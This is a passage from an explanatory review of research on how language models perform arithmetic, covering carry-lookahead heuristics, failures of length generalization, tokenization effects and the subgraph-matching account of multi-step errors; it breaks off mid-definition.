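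The calculation treats all 19 column sums as equally likely, which they are not. Only one pair of digits adds up to 0, but ten pairs out of 100 add up to 9. With uniformly random digits, the rule therefore has to guess in 10% of cases, and its expected accuracy is 95%. (This recalculation, and those that follow, are the reference's own arithmetic.)

The same problem affects sums of more than two numbers. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens digits add up to 28, and the carry into the hundreds could be 2 or 3. With four numbers, the column sums that leave the carry open are 7, 8, 9, 17, 18, 19, 27, 28 and 29. These are 9 of the 37 possible values, so the paper's method gives an expected accuracy of 87.8%. But they occur in 30% of cases, so the expected accuracy is 85%. In general, the last digit of a column sum is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, and c_max of those ten digits leave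 the carry open, so the expected accuracy is 1 − c_max/20.

| Numbers added | Paper's prediction | Prediction with random digits | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 97.4% | 95% | 94.6% | 97.1% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 90% | 87.8% | 85.1% |
| 4 | 87.8% | 85% | 79.2% | 83.4% |
| 5 | 82.6% | 80% | 72.3% | 80.4% |
| 6 | 77.3% | 75% | 64.3% | 66.1% |
| 7 | 71.9% | 70% | 50.7% | 35.7% |
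| 8 | 66.4% | 65% | 43.6% | 15.8% |
| 9 | 61.0% | 60% | 29.6% | 11.6% |
| 10 | 55.5% | 55% | 16.1% | 10.5% |
| 11 | 54.0% | 55% | 5.4% | 12.2% |

(For eleven numbers, the paper prints 54.0%, although its formula gives 55%.)

After the correction, the prediction no longer closely matches Gemma's accuracy at adding two numbers. Gemma's 97.1% is now two points above it, too large a gap to be chance with 5,000 problems. Mistral's 94.6% is closer to the corrected prediction than to the original one, but this is partly a coincidence. Weighting the five situations in the earlier table by how often they occur gives expected scores of about 97.7% for Gemma and 97.4% for Mistral. Gemma scored close to that, but Mistral makes roughly twice as many errors as expected, so about half of its errors must have some other source.

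With three to six numbers, the corrected predictions are generally closer to the results, though Mistral still falls further below them with each number added. From seven numbers onwards, both models do far worse than the rule predicts. Baeumel and colleagues suspect that the models saw few sums this long in training.

The paper treats the rule's accuracy as an upper bound, so only scores above it are evidence against the rule. The published version replaces Gemma-7B with two newer models, and the larger one, Gemma-2-9B, gets 98.8% of first digits right when adding two numbers, above even the uncorrected prediction. The bound also assumes that the model guesses blindly. When four numbers have a tens sum of 27, the carry into the hundreds is 3 only if the units add up to at least 30, which happens in about 2% of cases. A model that looked at one column but always chose the likelier carry could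 reach about 95% on four numbers, not 85%.

The average accuracies are weak evidence for the rule, because many other explanations would also predict that the first digit gets harder as more numbers are added. The main evidence for the rule is that errors concentrate at column sums of 9.

### Sums that span several tokens

Llama-3-8B writes a three-digit answer as a single token, so it has to compute all three digits at once. Probes could read all three digits, and the model scored 99% or 100% on each of the five sets. To make it anticipate a carry, Baeumel and colleagues gave it six-digit numbers, which it splits into two three-digit tokens. The thousands digit is the last digit of the first token, so the model has to write it before it writes the second token.

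Accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply when a carry started in the tens and cascaded through the hundreds, as in 111,382 + 111,634, but not when the hundreds carried directly, as in 111,721 + 111,435. In the published version, Llama-3-70B showed a similar pattern. It got the thousands digit right in 79% of sums without carries, 67% of those with a direct carry and 48% of those with a cascade.

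The evidence for Llama-3-70B is weaker than that for Mistral and Gemma. Llama-3-70B got the first digit wrong in 30% of the sums without carries, so something else was also going wrong. The experiment also had no set in which the hundreds digits add up to 9 and nothing carries, so a general tendency to miss carries could produce the same drop. The rough size of the sum is also harder to rule out as a cause, because 382 + 634 exceeds 1,000 by only 16, while 721 + 435 exceeds it by 156.

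### A circuit that signals the carry

A model could make these errors without any component that looks ahead. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) began the search for such a component in *Modular Arithmetic* by looking for groups of MLP neurons that each handle one digit position. For each position, they selected the neurons whose activations best distinguished the digit pairs there. They then copied a group's activations from one sum into another. Copying the units group from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578, for example, should change the answer to 573. Llama-3-8B's answer changed exactly as intended in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds.

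Some of the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues catalogued may be parts of calculations on single digits. In a small, qualitative check, a neuron for results between 900 and 999 belonged to the hundreds group, and a neuron for even results belonged to the units group. The groups don't seem to pass carries to one another, however, so Llama-3-8B must handle carries somewhere else. When the copied units came from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 carries, the model favoured 572 over 582.

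Gemma-2-9B, which writes one digit at a time, is arranged differently. Just before it writes the first digit of a three-digit sum, it has a large group for the hundreds, a smaller one for the tens, mostly in layers 28 to 31, and none for the units, as one would expect from the lookahead rule. For the published version of *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel and colleagues therefore copied the tens group from sums in which the tens carry into sums without a carry. In 347 + 231, for example, this should change the first digit from 5 to 6. Across 200 such pairs, the probability of the original digit fell by 49.6 percentage points and that of the digit one higher rose by 48.8.

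The intervention is good evidence that Gemma-2-9B uses the tens to anticipate a carry, but it does not show that the model ignores the units. The original search for neuron groups used only sums without carries, so it would have missed any neuron that activates only when the units reach 10. When the tens added up to 9, the model also got 94% of first digits right if the units carried and 80% if they did not, which would be impossible without some information about the units.

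Other work is consistent with a longer lookahead. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?*, found that a few attention heads in the middle layers control carries, and that each head handles carries of different lengths. They attribute failures on long sums to these heads lacking information from the whole sequence.

*The Shape of Addition* (2026) proposes that models represent the carry as a continuous quantity and then round it down. If each column counts a tenth as much as the one to its left, the carry into the hundreds column before rounding is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02 for 147 + 255, and 0.9 + 0.08 = 0.98 for 256 + 142. A little noise could push either value across 1 and cause an error. The proposal would explain why models do better than chance on column sums of 9, but it also predicts errors on sums such as 246 + 149, where the value is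 0.95 and Mistral and Gemma seem to have made hardly any.

*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) suggests that pretrained models may lack a complete carry mechanism because their training data never required them to learn one. It reports that a small transformer trained on multiplication did form an explicit representation of the incoming carry when the format put a space before each digit of the answer.

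### Carries in much longer sums

The lookahead rule applies to numbers of any length, unlike a range rule, which covers only certain numbers. It still becomes less reliable as numbers grow, because each additional column is another chance to guess wrong. With uniformly random digits, a model that followed the rule exactly would add two 20-digit numbers correctly about 38% of the time. Accuracy would fall with length even if every length had been common in training, so a decline does not by itself show a failure of length generalization.

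In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave such sums to larger models, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released in 2025. They asked each model to add two random numbers of equal length, from 1 to 100 digits, and write only the answer. As the numbers got longer, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code.

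Many of the errors were what Bie and colleagues call close carries, in which the model carries when a column's total, including any incoming carry, is 9, or fails to carry when the total is 10. Both kinds of error that the lookahead rule predicts are close carries, because they occur when a column's digits sum to 9, which gives a total of 9 without an incoming carry and 10 with one. But close carries also include errors on totals of 9 made from 8 plus a carry and totals of 10 made without one, where the rule predicts no errors. Bie and colleagues don't separate these cases, so their results are compatible with the rule but don't confirm it.

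Bie and colleagues tested whether an error at one close carry makes another more likely. If a model fails at each close carry independently with probability p, it gets a sum with n close carries right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. They selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long, and recorded how many close carries each model got through before its first carry error. The results were often close to what independent errors would produce, especially for Gemma 3 27B, although several models made fewer errors at the last close carry.

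Close carries account for most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, but not most of GPT-5's or Gemini 2.5 Pro's. These two models more often misalign the numbers, as if one had been shifted sideways before the addition. For 555,555 + 123,456, shifting the first number one place to the left would give 5,679,006. No rule about carries predicts these errors, because the model is adding the wrong pairs of digits.

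## What breaks when numbers are longer than in training

Outsiders cannot inspect the training data of the frontier models that shift a number sideways before adding it, so they cannot tell whether a 60-digit sum is longer than any in that data. Researchers who study what happens beyond the trained length usually train their own models. In the standard experiment, they train a model on sums of up to n digits, check that it can add unseen pairs of that size, and then give it longer ones. A model that had learned column addition should be able to add the longer numbers without further training.

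### Train on short sums, test on long ones

Addition has long been difficult for neural networks. Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021), in *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, cite a 1985 paper on backpropagation, now the standard training method, which reported that addition was the only problem where training reliably got stuck in a poor solution. Later networks designed for arithmetic could often add numbers longer than those in training, but general-purpose networks could not.

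Nogueira and colleagues first compared ways of writing numbers for T5, a family of pretrained transformers that read a question and write an answer. The best format puts the place value after each digit, so 832 becomes "8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0". After training on only 1,000 sums in this format, a T5 model with 220 million parameters scored close to 100% on sums of up to 15 digits. With ordinary numerals, it scored zero from 5 digits upwards, perhaps because the tokenizer might split 132 into "1" and "32" but 232 into "23" and "2". In these tests, the training sums were as long as the test sums. With 10 million training sums, the model scored above 99.9% on 30-digit addition in almost every format, so it can learn long sums when training includes them.

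To test length generalization, the team trained models on numbers of up to 50 digits and tested them on numbers that mostly had 60. The table also includes models trained on numbers of up to 60 digits, and models that wrote the answer starting with the units digit.

| Parameters | Trained to 60 digits | Trained to 50 digits | Trained to 50 digits, units first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 million | 99.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
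| 220 million | 100.0% | 86.2% | 0.0% |
| 770 million | 99.9% | 44.2% | 0.3% |
| 3 billion | 100.0% | 98.8% | 97.4% |

The largest model seems to have solved the problem, but its success depended on training with very long numbers. When Nogueira and colleagues trained the three larger models on numbers of up to 15 digits, all three scored zero on 20-digit numbers. More data did not help. A 770-million-parameter model trained on up to 30 digits got between 20% and 50% of 60-digit sums right, whether it trained on 100,000 or 10 million examples. Changing only the random seed for the training data changed such scores by 20 to 40 points. As training went on, accuracy on longer numbers eventually began to fall, while accuracy within the trained range stayed at 100%. Evidently, several solutions fit the training data equally well, and only some of them extend to longer numbers.

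The last column of the table shows that writing the units first made the smaller models worse. If failed lookahead were what stopped models at the trained length, this order should have helped, because the model has already computed each carry by the time it needs it. Nogueira and colleagues suspect that a model writing in this order tends to stop once it reaches the greatest length it saw in training. In the usual order, the model begins by writing the highest place value, such as "10e60", which fixes the length of the answer.

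Models also failed when they wrote digits in the usual order, but for a different reason. One model that had trained on up to 30 digits wrote the place values of a 61-digit answer correctly from 10e60 down to 10e38, skipped the next ten, and continued from 10e27 to 10e0 without a gap. Every place value after the skip had occurred in its training, while seven of the ten it skipped lay outside the trained range. Nogueira and colleagues saw the same skipping across model sizes and lengths. It is an error in tracking digit position rather than in adding or carrying.

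Wei (2026), in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, describes length failure as a sudden drop from near-perfect accuracy to guessing as soon as inputs exceed the trained range. The zero accuracy at 20 digits fits this description, but the 98.8% at 60 digits does not. Wei also argues that any accuracy below 100% proves that a model has not learned the rule. That seems too strong, because people who know column addition still make occasional mistakes, and a network might make similar mistakes while following a general procedure.

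### How accuracy falls in pretrained models

Accuracy declines much more gently in pretrained models. Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, gave 12 models sums of two numbers below 2⁶⁴, which has 20 digits. Overall accuracy ranged from 43% for Llama3.1-8B to 99.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with Qwen2.5-7B at 83%. They also report Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by length, for bare sums and for the same kind of sums inside short word problems.

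| Digits | Bare sum | Word problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| 3 | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| 5 | 91.4% | 98.0% |
| 8 | 83.7% | 95.1% |
| 10 | 79.3% | 86.6% |
| 13 | 79.0% | 82.1% |
| 16 | 67.9% | 80.4% |
| 20 | 57.7% | 68.0% |

Accuracy in the table never drops sharply enough to suggest that the training data ended at a particular length. Qwen2.5-7B scored 91%, 79%, 71% and 58% on bare sums of 5, 10, 15 and 20 digits. A constant 2.7% risk of error per digit would give 87%, 76%, 66% and 58%, so the same imperfect method at every length could produce these scores.

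Yan and colleagues put more weight on a different pattern. They report that in many models, accuracy drops at 4 to 6 digits and then recovers at 8 to 10. A single procedure repeated column by column should not work better on longer numbers, so they infer that the models use separate rules for particular lengths. They present Qwen2.5-7B as an example, but its accuracy falls at every step from 4 digits to 9 and then stays level until 13. Their claim therefore depends on the curves for the other models.

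Even a real recovery in accuracy as numbers get longer could come from how the tokenizer splits them rather than from length-specific arithmetic. Bie and colleagues found that GPT-5 adds long numbers more accurately when the number of digits is a multiple of three. Its tokenizer splits a number into groups of three digits from the left, so other lengths leave a shorter token of one or two digits at the end.

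Yan and colleagues ran two further tests of whether models have learned the rule for addition. In the first, they replaced each digit with an arbitrary letter and explained the code, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 7.5%. In the second, some models violated commutativity in up to 20% of pairs, getting A + B right but B + A wrong. Both results are evidence against an abstract grasp of addition, but both could have other causes. The letter test also requires the model to translate the letters into digits and its answer back into letters, and any model that errs partly at random will sometimes get only one of two equivalent sums right.

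Comparing a model's internal mechanism at different lengths would give more direct evidence. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) reports such a comparison for Gemma-2-2b, a model with about 2 billion parameters, on sums of numbers with up to nine digits. It concludes that the model does not learn general rules for addition. This fits a heuristic ensemble, although small models are the least likely to have learned such rules.

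### A model that has seen every digit rule

Column addition of two numbers rests on 200 small facts. For each of the 100 pairs of digits, with or without an incoming carry, one has to know which digit to write and whether to carry:

(first digit, second digit, carry in) → (digit to write, carry out)

Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, trained very small transformers on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and then tested them on three-digit sums. The training sums contain all 200 digit facts, so a missing fact cannot explain any failure on the three-digit sums.

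The smaller of Shintani's two designs has one layer and represents each character as a vector of 16 numbers. The model reads and writes sums one character at a time, with each number padded with zeros to a fixed width, as in "49+07=056". After training, it got 92.0% of these sums right. When Shintani added one more zero in front of every number, as in "049+007=0056", accuracy on the same sums fell to 0.08%.

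The longer format used the same arithmetic but changed the position of almost every character. The model used a learned position encoding, in which each slot in the string has its own vector, adjusted during training. In the longer format, the plus sign is in the fourth slot, which had always held a digit during training, and the last three characters of the answer are in slots that the shorter format never fills. Shintani tried three other encodings that give the model more information about place value or about the symmetry between the two numbers. None got more than 0.02% of the complete answers right, though two of them made individual characters more predictable. These were simplified versions of published methods, so the result is weak evidence about how well the originals work, which a later section covers. Adding the same 10,000 sums in the longer format to the training data raised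 accuracy on that format to 44.3%, but accuracy on the original format fell to 58.9%.

**The hundreds digit as a carry flag.** With the layout problem reduced, Shintani tested true three-digit sums such as 241 + 320, and the models still got almost none right. No training sum exceeds 99 + 99 = 198, so the hundreds digit of the answer is always 0 or 1, and it is 1 exactly when the tens carry. A model can therefore fit the training data perfectly by writing the carry from the tens in the hundreds place, without adding the hundreds digits. On 241 + 320, this rule gives a hundreds digit of 0 instead of 5.

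The models' logits matched this explanation, because the digit that the carry rule predicts scored far higher than the correct one. Adding training examples that targeted the error reversed this order, but adding the same amount of other data did not. The targeted examples also roughly halved the model's attention to the lower digits when it wrote the hundreds digit. However, accuracy on complete answers rose only to between 2.5% and 4.5%, depending on the type of sum.

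**Correct upper digits, wrong lower digits.** Most of the remaining failures were errors in the lower digits. On sums with no carry into the hundreds, the targeted examples raised the share of answers with the top two digits right from almost zero to 69%, but only 5% of those answers also had the last two digits right. The model could add tens and units in short sums, but it could not produce the right tens and units alongside upper digits it had not written in training.

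To find out what was missing, Shintani tested four equal-sized sets of extra data on models that had already received the carry repair. On sums with no carry into the hundreds, accuracy was 31.0% with the control set, 32.6% with examples that taught only the upper digits, 39.6% with examples that taught only the lower digits, and 54.1% with examples that taught the lower digits together with the correct upper ones. A larger model, with two layers and vectors of 32 numbers, also did best with this last set.

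Among the larger model's remaining wrong answers with correct upper digits, at least 95% were wrong only in the tens digit. That digit tended to be too low when the tens column did not carry and too high when it did. Shintani added examples that targeted this bias and tested them against another control. On the hardest sums, which carry into the thousands, accuracy was 82.2% with these examples and 66.4% without them. The targeted examples gave better results in 9 of 10 paired training runs.

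The last three comparisons come from separate experiments, so these percentages do not trace the progress of one model. Each comparison is between a repaired group and a control group that received the same amount of extra data. Because each repair consists of new training data aimed at the error, the later scores show which kind of example removes which error, not how well a model generalizes from two-digit sums.

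The study also has a single author and tests only very small models. Its evidence comes from answers, logits and attention patterns, and it does not identify a circuit that implements the claimed carry rule. Large models are trained on numbers of many lengths, so their training would not favor treating the hundreds digit as a flag. But a model of any size could learn a partial rule that is right for every training example and gives a wrong digit on a longer sum.

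### What a random hold-out can and cannot detect

The 200 digit facts also reveal a weakness in a common test of generalization, in which researchers train on a random 80% of the sums and measure accuracy on the other 20%. Shintani checked this test with a simple baseline that collects digit facts from the training sums and uses them to answer the test sums. On a random split of the two-digit sums, the training set contained every fact, and the baseline scored 100%.

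A network could match that score with one set of addition facts for the units and another for the tens, each tied to its own positions in the string. It would answer every held-out sum correctly but have no facts for a hundreds column. A random hold-out can therefore rule out memorized sums, but it can't show whether a model reuses the same facts in a new column. Testing that requires choosing specific cases to withhold.

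Shintani built four structured splits of this kind and ran the baseline on each, with and without assuming that 3 + 8 and 8 + 3 are the same.

| What training leaves out | Baseline | Baseline with swapping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing in particular (random split) | 100% | 100% |
| Certain pairs of units digits | 0% | 85.0% |
| Certain combinations of tens digits and carry | 0% | 70.1% |
| Sustained chains of carries | 0% | 0% |
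| One order of certain sums | 9.1% | 100% |

A low baseline score confirms that a split withholds something, but a model's failure on that split may not show that it can't combine known parts. Column addition with 7 and 8 requires knowing that they make 15. If a split removes both 7 + 8 and 8 + 7 from training, failure shows only that the model lacks that fact. The three-digit sums are a fairer test of compositional generalization than most of these splits, because training has covered every digit fact they require.

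### Separating the rival causes

Several things could go wrong when numbers become longer, and each should leave different traces.

| Proposed cause | Errors should depend on | What should help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained positions | Where the digits stand in the string | Familiar sums written in the new positions |
| Diluted attention | The length of the whole input | A shorter input with the same sum |
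| Tokenization | Where the token boundaries fall | Another way of splitting the same numbers |
| Missing digit rules | Particular digit pairs, at any length | Examples of those pairs |
| Heuristic ensemble | The size and digits of the numbers | New rules for the new range |

Shintani's test with added zeros gives the clearest evidence that untrained positions cause errors. The sum 49 + 7 has the same size, last digit and parity with or without the added zeros, so any heuristic that responds to the values of the numbers should still favour 56. Accuracy also recovered a good part of the way once the model had seen familiar sums in the wider format, as this explanation predicts. The test cannot rule out heuristics tied to particular positions, since these would fail in the same way. Untrained positions are a less likely cause of errors on 20-digit numbers in large pretrained models, which train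 on texts of thousands of tokens and so have seen digits in nearly every position that a short prompt uses.

**Diluted attention.** An attention head turns its scores for all the tokens into weights that add up to 1. Suppose that the right token scores s points higher than each of the other n − 1 tokens. Its weight is then

eˢ / (eˢ + n − 1)

With s = 5, the right token gets 89% of the weight among 20 tokens but only 43% among 200. A head that reliably picks out one digit in a short sum could therefore blur several digits together in a long one, and accuracy would decline smoothly. Wang and colleagues make a related suggestion, that the heads which handle carries lack a view of the whole sequence, but this concerns what the heads attend to, not how thinly they spread their weight.

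Yan and colleagues' word problems partly test whether input length is the main difficulty, because they surround the numbers with extra text. Qwen2.5-7B scored higher with this text than without it at every reported number length except 18 digits, where the two scores were equal. If input length were the main difficulty, the extra text should have lowered accuracy. However, a sentence or two adds few tokens, and the more natural wording may have helped for other reasons.

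Dilution also predicts that counting accuracy should fall steadily as lists get longer. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked seven open-weight models to count the items in lists of 3 to 15. Several models instead did worse on odd lengths than on even ones. In one comparison, Qwen2.5-32B was right every time for 10 items but only 5% of the time for 11. When models answered wrongly, a probe could still read the true count from their internal state in 85% to 96% of cases, so the information had usually survived the attention layers. The paper does not claim to refute dilution in general, and lists of 15 items are too short to be a strong test of it.

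**Tokenization.** The misalignment errors that Bie and colleagues found follow token boundaries. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which read three digits per token, most often shift one number by three places. Gemini 2.5 and Gemma 3, which read single digits, typically shift it by one place, so in both cases the shift is one token wide. Rules about ranges or remainders would not explain this pattern. The models with single-digit tokens misaligned numbers more often overall, so multi-digit tokens cannot be the underlying cause of misalignment. Token length seems to determine how far a number shifts when the model misaligns it.

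The list-counting experiment also suggests that more tokens do not necessarily make a task harder. Replacing common words with random strings gave each item about four times as many tokens, but all seven models became more accurate, by 7 to 24 points. This may be because the random strings are easier to tell apart.

Missing digit rules cannot explain the failures of Shintani's models, because all 200 digit facts occur in training. They are also an implausible cause in large models, which answer nearly all one-digit sums correctly. Shintani's models did not apply the digit facts in a new column and used the carry-flag rule instead.

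**Heuristic ensembles.** A model that added long numbers using only range and remainder rules should, like the toy ensemble, get the last digits right and the leading digits wrong. The errors of frontier models mostly look different. Misalignment and close carries together account for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, so failed range rules can explain few of them. The evidence is less clear for GPT-5, where these two types cover only 62.9% of errors. Errors on close carries may still come from a heuristic, the lookahead rule, but that rule's failures do not depend on unfamiliar lengths.

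Two models that make the same error may make it for different reasons. Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 2-27B both tend to turn an odd count into a nearby even number. Ait Hou and colleagues found that reversing and halving the output of a late MLP layer corrected about 20% of these errors in Qwen, but 5.5% in Gemma. An error pattern can therefore rule out some explanations of a length failure, but finding the mechanism requires intervening on the particular model that fails.

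## Solving multi-step tasks by matching fragments of seen calculations

Adding longer numbers means repeating the same step more often. Multiplication, logic puzzles and many other tasks also require a model to combine the results of different steps. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu et al., 2023) proposed that language models fail as such tasks grow because they rely on recalling fragments of calculations from their training data. This recall is called subgraph matching, after the diagrams the paper uses to describe each task. Much later work starts from this explanation.

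### The computation graph of 7 × 49

A computation graph has a node for every value in a calculation, and arrows lead to each node from the values used to compute it. Long multiplication of 7 × 49 gives the graph below. A node's layer is the length of the longest path to it from an input.

| Layer | Operation | Values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Read the input digits | 7, 4, 9 |
| 1 | Multiply single digits | 7 × 9 = 63, 7 × 4 = 28 |
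| 2 | Split 63 into digit and carry | 3 and 6 |
| 3 | Add the carry to 28 | 34 |
| 4 | Split 34 into digit and carry | 4 and 3 |
| 5 | Join the digits | 343 |

The graph's depth is its highest layer, which is 5 here. Depth approximates how many steps must be done in sequence. Width is meant to measure how many values a solver must keep in mind at once, and Dziri and colleagues define it as the most common distance between a node and its nearest input. They also use a simpler measure, average parallelism, which is the number of nodes divided by the depth. With 11 nodes, this graph has an average parallelism of 2.2.

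A node's full computation consists of the node and everything that leads to it. In 7 × 49, the units digit 3 is computed from 7, 9 and 63, and the same fragment occurs whenever 7 multiplies a number that ends in 9. The computation of 34 includes all three input digits, and all of it recurs in 7 × 149. A model that had seen 7 × 49 in training could recall the 34 and would only have to work out 7 × 1 + 3 = 10 to reach 1,043.

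Long multiplication also relies on recalled facts such as 7 × 9 = 63, but only for single digits. A model that depends on larger fragments will fail when a problem requires an unfamiliar one.

### Three tasks and the models of early 2023

Besides multiplication, Dziri and colleagues used logic grid puzzles and a dynamic programming problem. A logic grid puzzle describes a row of houses and asks who lives in each one and what their attributes are. Suppose there are three houses, Arnold lives in the third, Eric loves basketball, and the tennis fan and the soccer fan are neighbours. If those two fans lived in the first two houses, Eric would be in the third, which is Arnold's. So the fans must live in the last two, and Eric lives in the first. Each deduction like this fills in part of a table, and the partly filled tables are the nodes of the graph.

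The dynamic programming problem gives a list of integers and asks for the selection with the highest sum, in which no two chosen numbers may be neighbours. Let aᵢ be the number at position i and dᵢ the best sum available from that position onwards. Then

dᵢ = max(dᵢ₊₁, aᵢ + dᵢ₊₂, 0)

because a solver either skips aᵢ or takes it and skips the next number. For the list 3, 2, 1, 5, 2, working from right to left gives best sums of 2, 5, 5, 7 and 8, and the solution is to take 3 and 5.

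The team tested models between January and May 2023. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and ChatGPT did so 55% of the time. On all three tasks, accuracy fell to nearly zero as the problems got larger. These scores describe models from that period, and the fine-tuning experiments matter more for the explanation.

In those experiments, Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems of up to three by three and four by two digits, and held out 10% of the problems for testing. The model was nearly perfect on held-out problems of the trained sizes, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. The result was similar for the dynamic programming problem, where they trained on lists of up to five numbers and tested on lists of six to ten. The same pattern held for puzzles, and when they split the data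 by the depth or width of the graph.

They then trained GPT-3 on scratchpads, which spell out every step of the calculation before the answer. The multiplication scratchpads covered problems of up to three by two digits. The model was again almost perfect inside the trained range and failed outside it. Including scratchpads in the prompt helped GPT-4 on most problem sizes, but its accuracy still fell towards zero as problems grew.

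Longer training did not help either. The team continued training on multiplication for 420,000 steps without scratchpads and 30,000 steps with them, long after accuracy on the trained sizes had levelled off. They saw no grokking, the late jump in accuracy that some small networks show. Cost limited these experiments. The team estimated that training GPT-3 on every product of up to five by five digits would have cost $12 million, or $700 million with scratchpads.

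GPT-3's tokenizer could have caused some of the failures, so the team also trained GPT-2-XL from scratch with one token per digit, on 90 million products of up to four by four digits. The model still failed on three-by-three-digit test problems. Since its training data included problems of that size, this result suggests that the model had difficulty learning multiplication itself, not just generalizing to larger problems.

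### Which digits a model can guess

Models that got a product wrong often had some of its digits right. To predict which ones, Dziri and colleagues calculated how much a few input digits reveal about each output digit:

relative information gain = (H(Y) − H(Y|X)) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the entropy of the output digit Y, which measures how uncertain Y is before the inputs are known. H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains once the input digits X are known. A gain of 0 means that X gives no information about Y, and a gain of 1 means that X determines Y. The values for two numbers of three to five digits are as follows.

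| Output digit | Known input digits | Relative information gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last | Last digit of one number | 0.22 |
| Last | Last digits of both | 1.00 |
| Second to last | Last digits of both | 0.10 |
| First | First digit of one number | 0.20 |
| First | First digits of both | 0.79 |
| Second | First digits of both | 0.09 |

In 347 × 862 = 299,114, the 7 and the 2 determine the final 4, while the 3 and the 8 make the leading 2 likely. The four digits in between depend on more of the input digits. A model that learned only the strongest correlations should therefore get the first and last digits of a product right more often than the middle ones. GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 did so, with and without scratchpads. They also predicted the number of trailing zeros and the rough size of the answer well, even where they almost never got the whole product right.

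This success is what one would expect from learned correlations, but it does not prove that the models skipped the calculation. A model that carried out long multiplication unreliably could produce a similar pattern. It would tend to get the last digit right because the procedure produces that digit first, and a small error in a middle column would usually leave the first digit unchanged.

Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, tested the role of correlations more directly by changing how small transformers were trained to add four numbers below 1,000. A single input digit gives some information about the leading digit of the answer, but it gives information about a lower digit only when the carry out of that digit's column is also known. When the team randomized the thousands digit of every training answer, the models failed to learn the lower digits, even though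 those were still correct. Accuracy on the lower digits also stayed near chance when the answers were intact but the thousands digit was excluded from the training loss. The available correlations therefore affect what a small model can learn, though Zhao and colleagues did not identify the circuits involved.

### Fragments that recur in the training data

The main evidence for subgraph matching is a comparison of right and wrong answers. For each test problem in multiplication and dynamic programming, Dziri and colleagues counted how often the full computation of each node occurred in the training data, then averaged the counts by depth. At shallow depths, fragments from correctly solved problems had occurred significantly more often than fragments from problems the model got wrong. At greater depths, both averages approached zero because the team had kept training and test problems separate.

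A model that recalled fragments would produce this difference, but so could a model that worked another way. Fragments that involve few input digits recur in many problems, but they also tend to belong to smaller problems, which would be easier for any method. Grouping by depth removes only part of this effect. Separating frequency from difficulty would require training models on data in which equally hard fragments occur at different rates.

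The way the team counted fragments may also have created part of the difference. Their formal definition uses the graph that the model wrote, including its mistakes. If a model writes 7 × 9 = 62, neither that fragment nor any later value that depends on it can match correct training data. Wrong answers would therefore contain fewer familiar fragments even if the model followed a general procedure and made random slips. Counting fragments in the correct graph would avoid this problem, and the team's informal description, which refers to the partial computations "needed to solve an instance", suggests that they did this. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the difference comes from this effect.

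Dziri and colleagues acknowledge that, without access to the models' activations, they could only establish correlations between a model's output and the text before it. They could not check whether a model retrieved a stored fragment, or remove a fragment to see whether the answer changed.

### Errors inside the written steps

Scratchpads allowed the team to check every intermediate value. They sorted the nodes of each written calculation into four categories.

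| Category | What happens | Example for 7 × 49 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully correct | The step and everything before it are right | 7 × 9 = 63 |
| Local error | The inputs are right but the step is wrong | 7 × 9 = 62 |
| Propagation error | The step is right but an input is wrong | After 62, the model writes 2 as the units digit |
| Restoration error | The step is wrong but gives the right value | After 62, the model writes 3 as the units digit |

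Nearly all nodes in the early layers were fully correct, but the share of fully correct nodes fell sharply towards zero in later layers. Propagation errors were usually more common than local errors. Dziri and colleagues conclude that models can carry out single steps, perhaps from memory, but cannot plan and combine them.

Propagation errors are ambiguous evidence for that conclusion. A model that makes one is applying the correct operation to an incorrect value. Someone who wrote 62 by mistake and then followed long multiplication faithfully would do the same, and a single early slip would spoil every later value that depends on it. The team's mathematical argument that small error rates compound over many steps also applies to general procedures.

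Restoration errors are harder to reconcile with step-by-step calculation, since a model that used its written 62 would be unlikely to write 3 next. They were common in the puzzles and the dynamic programming problem but rare in multiplication. The final answers in multiplication still cast doubt on step-by-step calculation. Among correct answers to four-by-two-digit products, a size left out of the scratchpad training, 82.3% followed written steps that contained at least one error.

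The team suspect that the models had memorized products during pretraining, where bare answers are more common than worked steps. But there are 810,000 products of this size, and few can be common in ordinary text. The model could also have estimated parts of the answer directly from the question, using correlations like those found with information gain. Because the model mostly failed on sizes outside its training, the 82.3% probably describes a small number of answers. The team also counted any value missing from the reference graph as wrong, so a valid step written in an unusual way could count as an error. The figure is still good evidence that some answers did not come from the written steps, though it does not show where they came from.

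### A testable definition of pattern matching

"Pattern matching" explains little unless it excludes some results. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, gave it a definition that depends only on the training data, through what they call coverage. In their basic task, each input has three tokens, and two functions produce the answer:

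b = f₁(x₁, x₂)

t = f₂(b, x₃)

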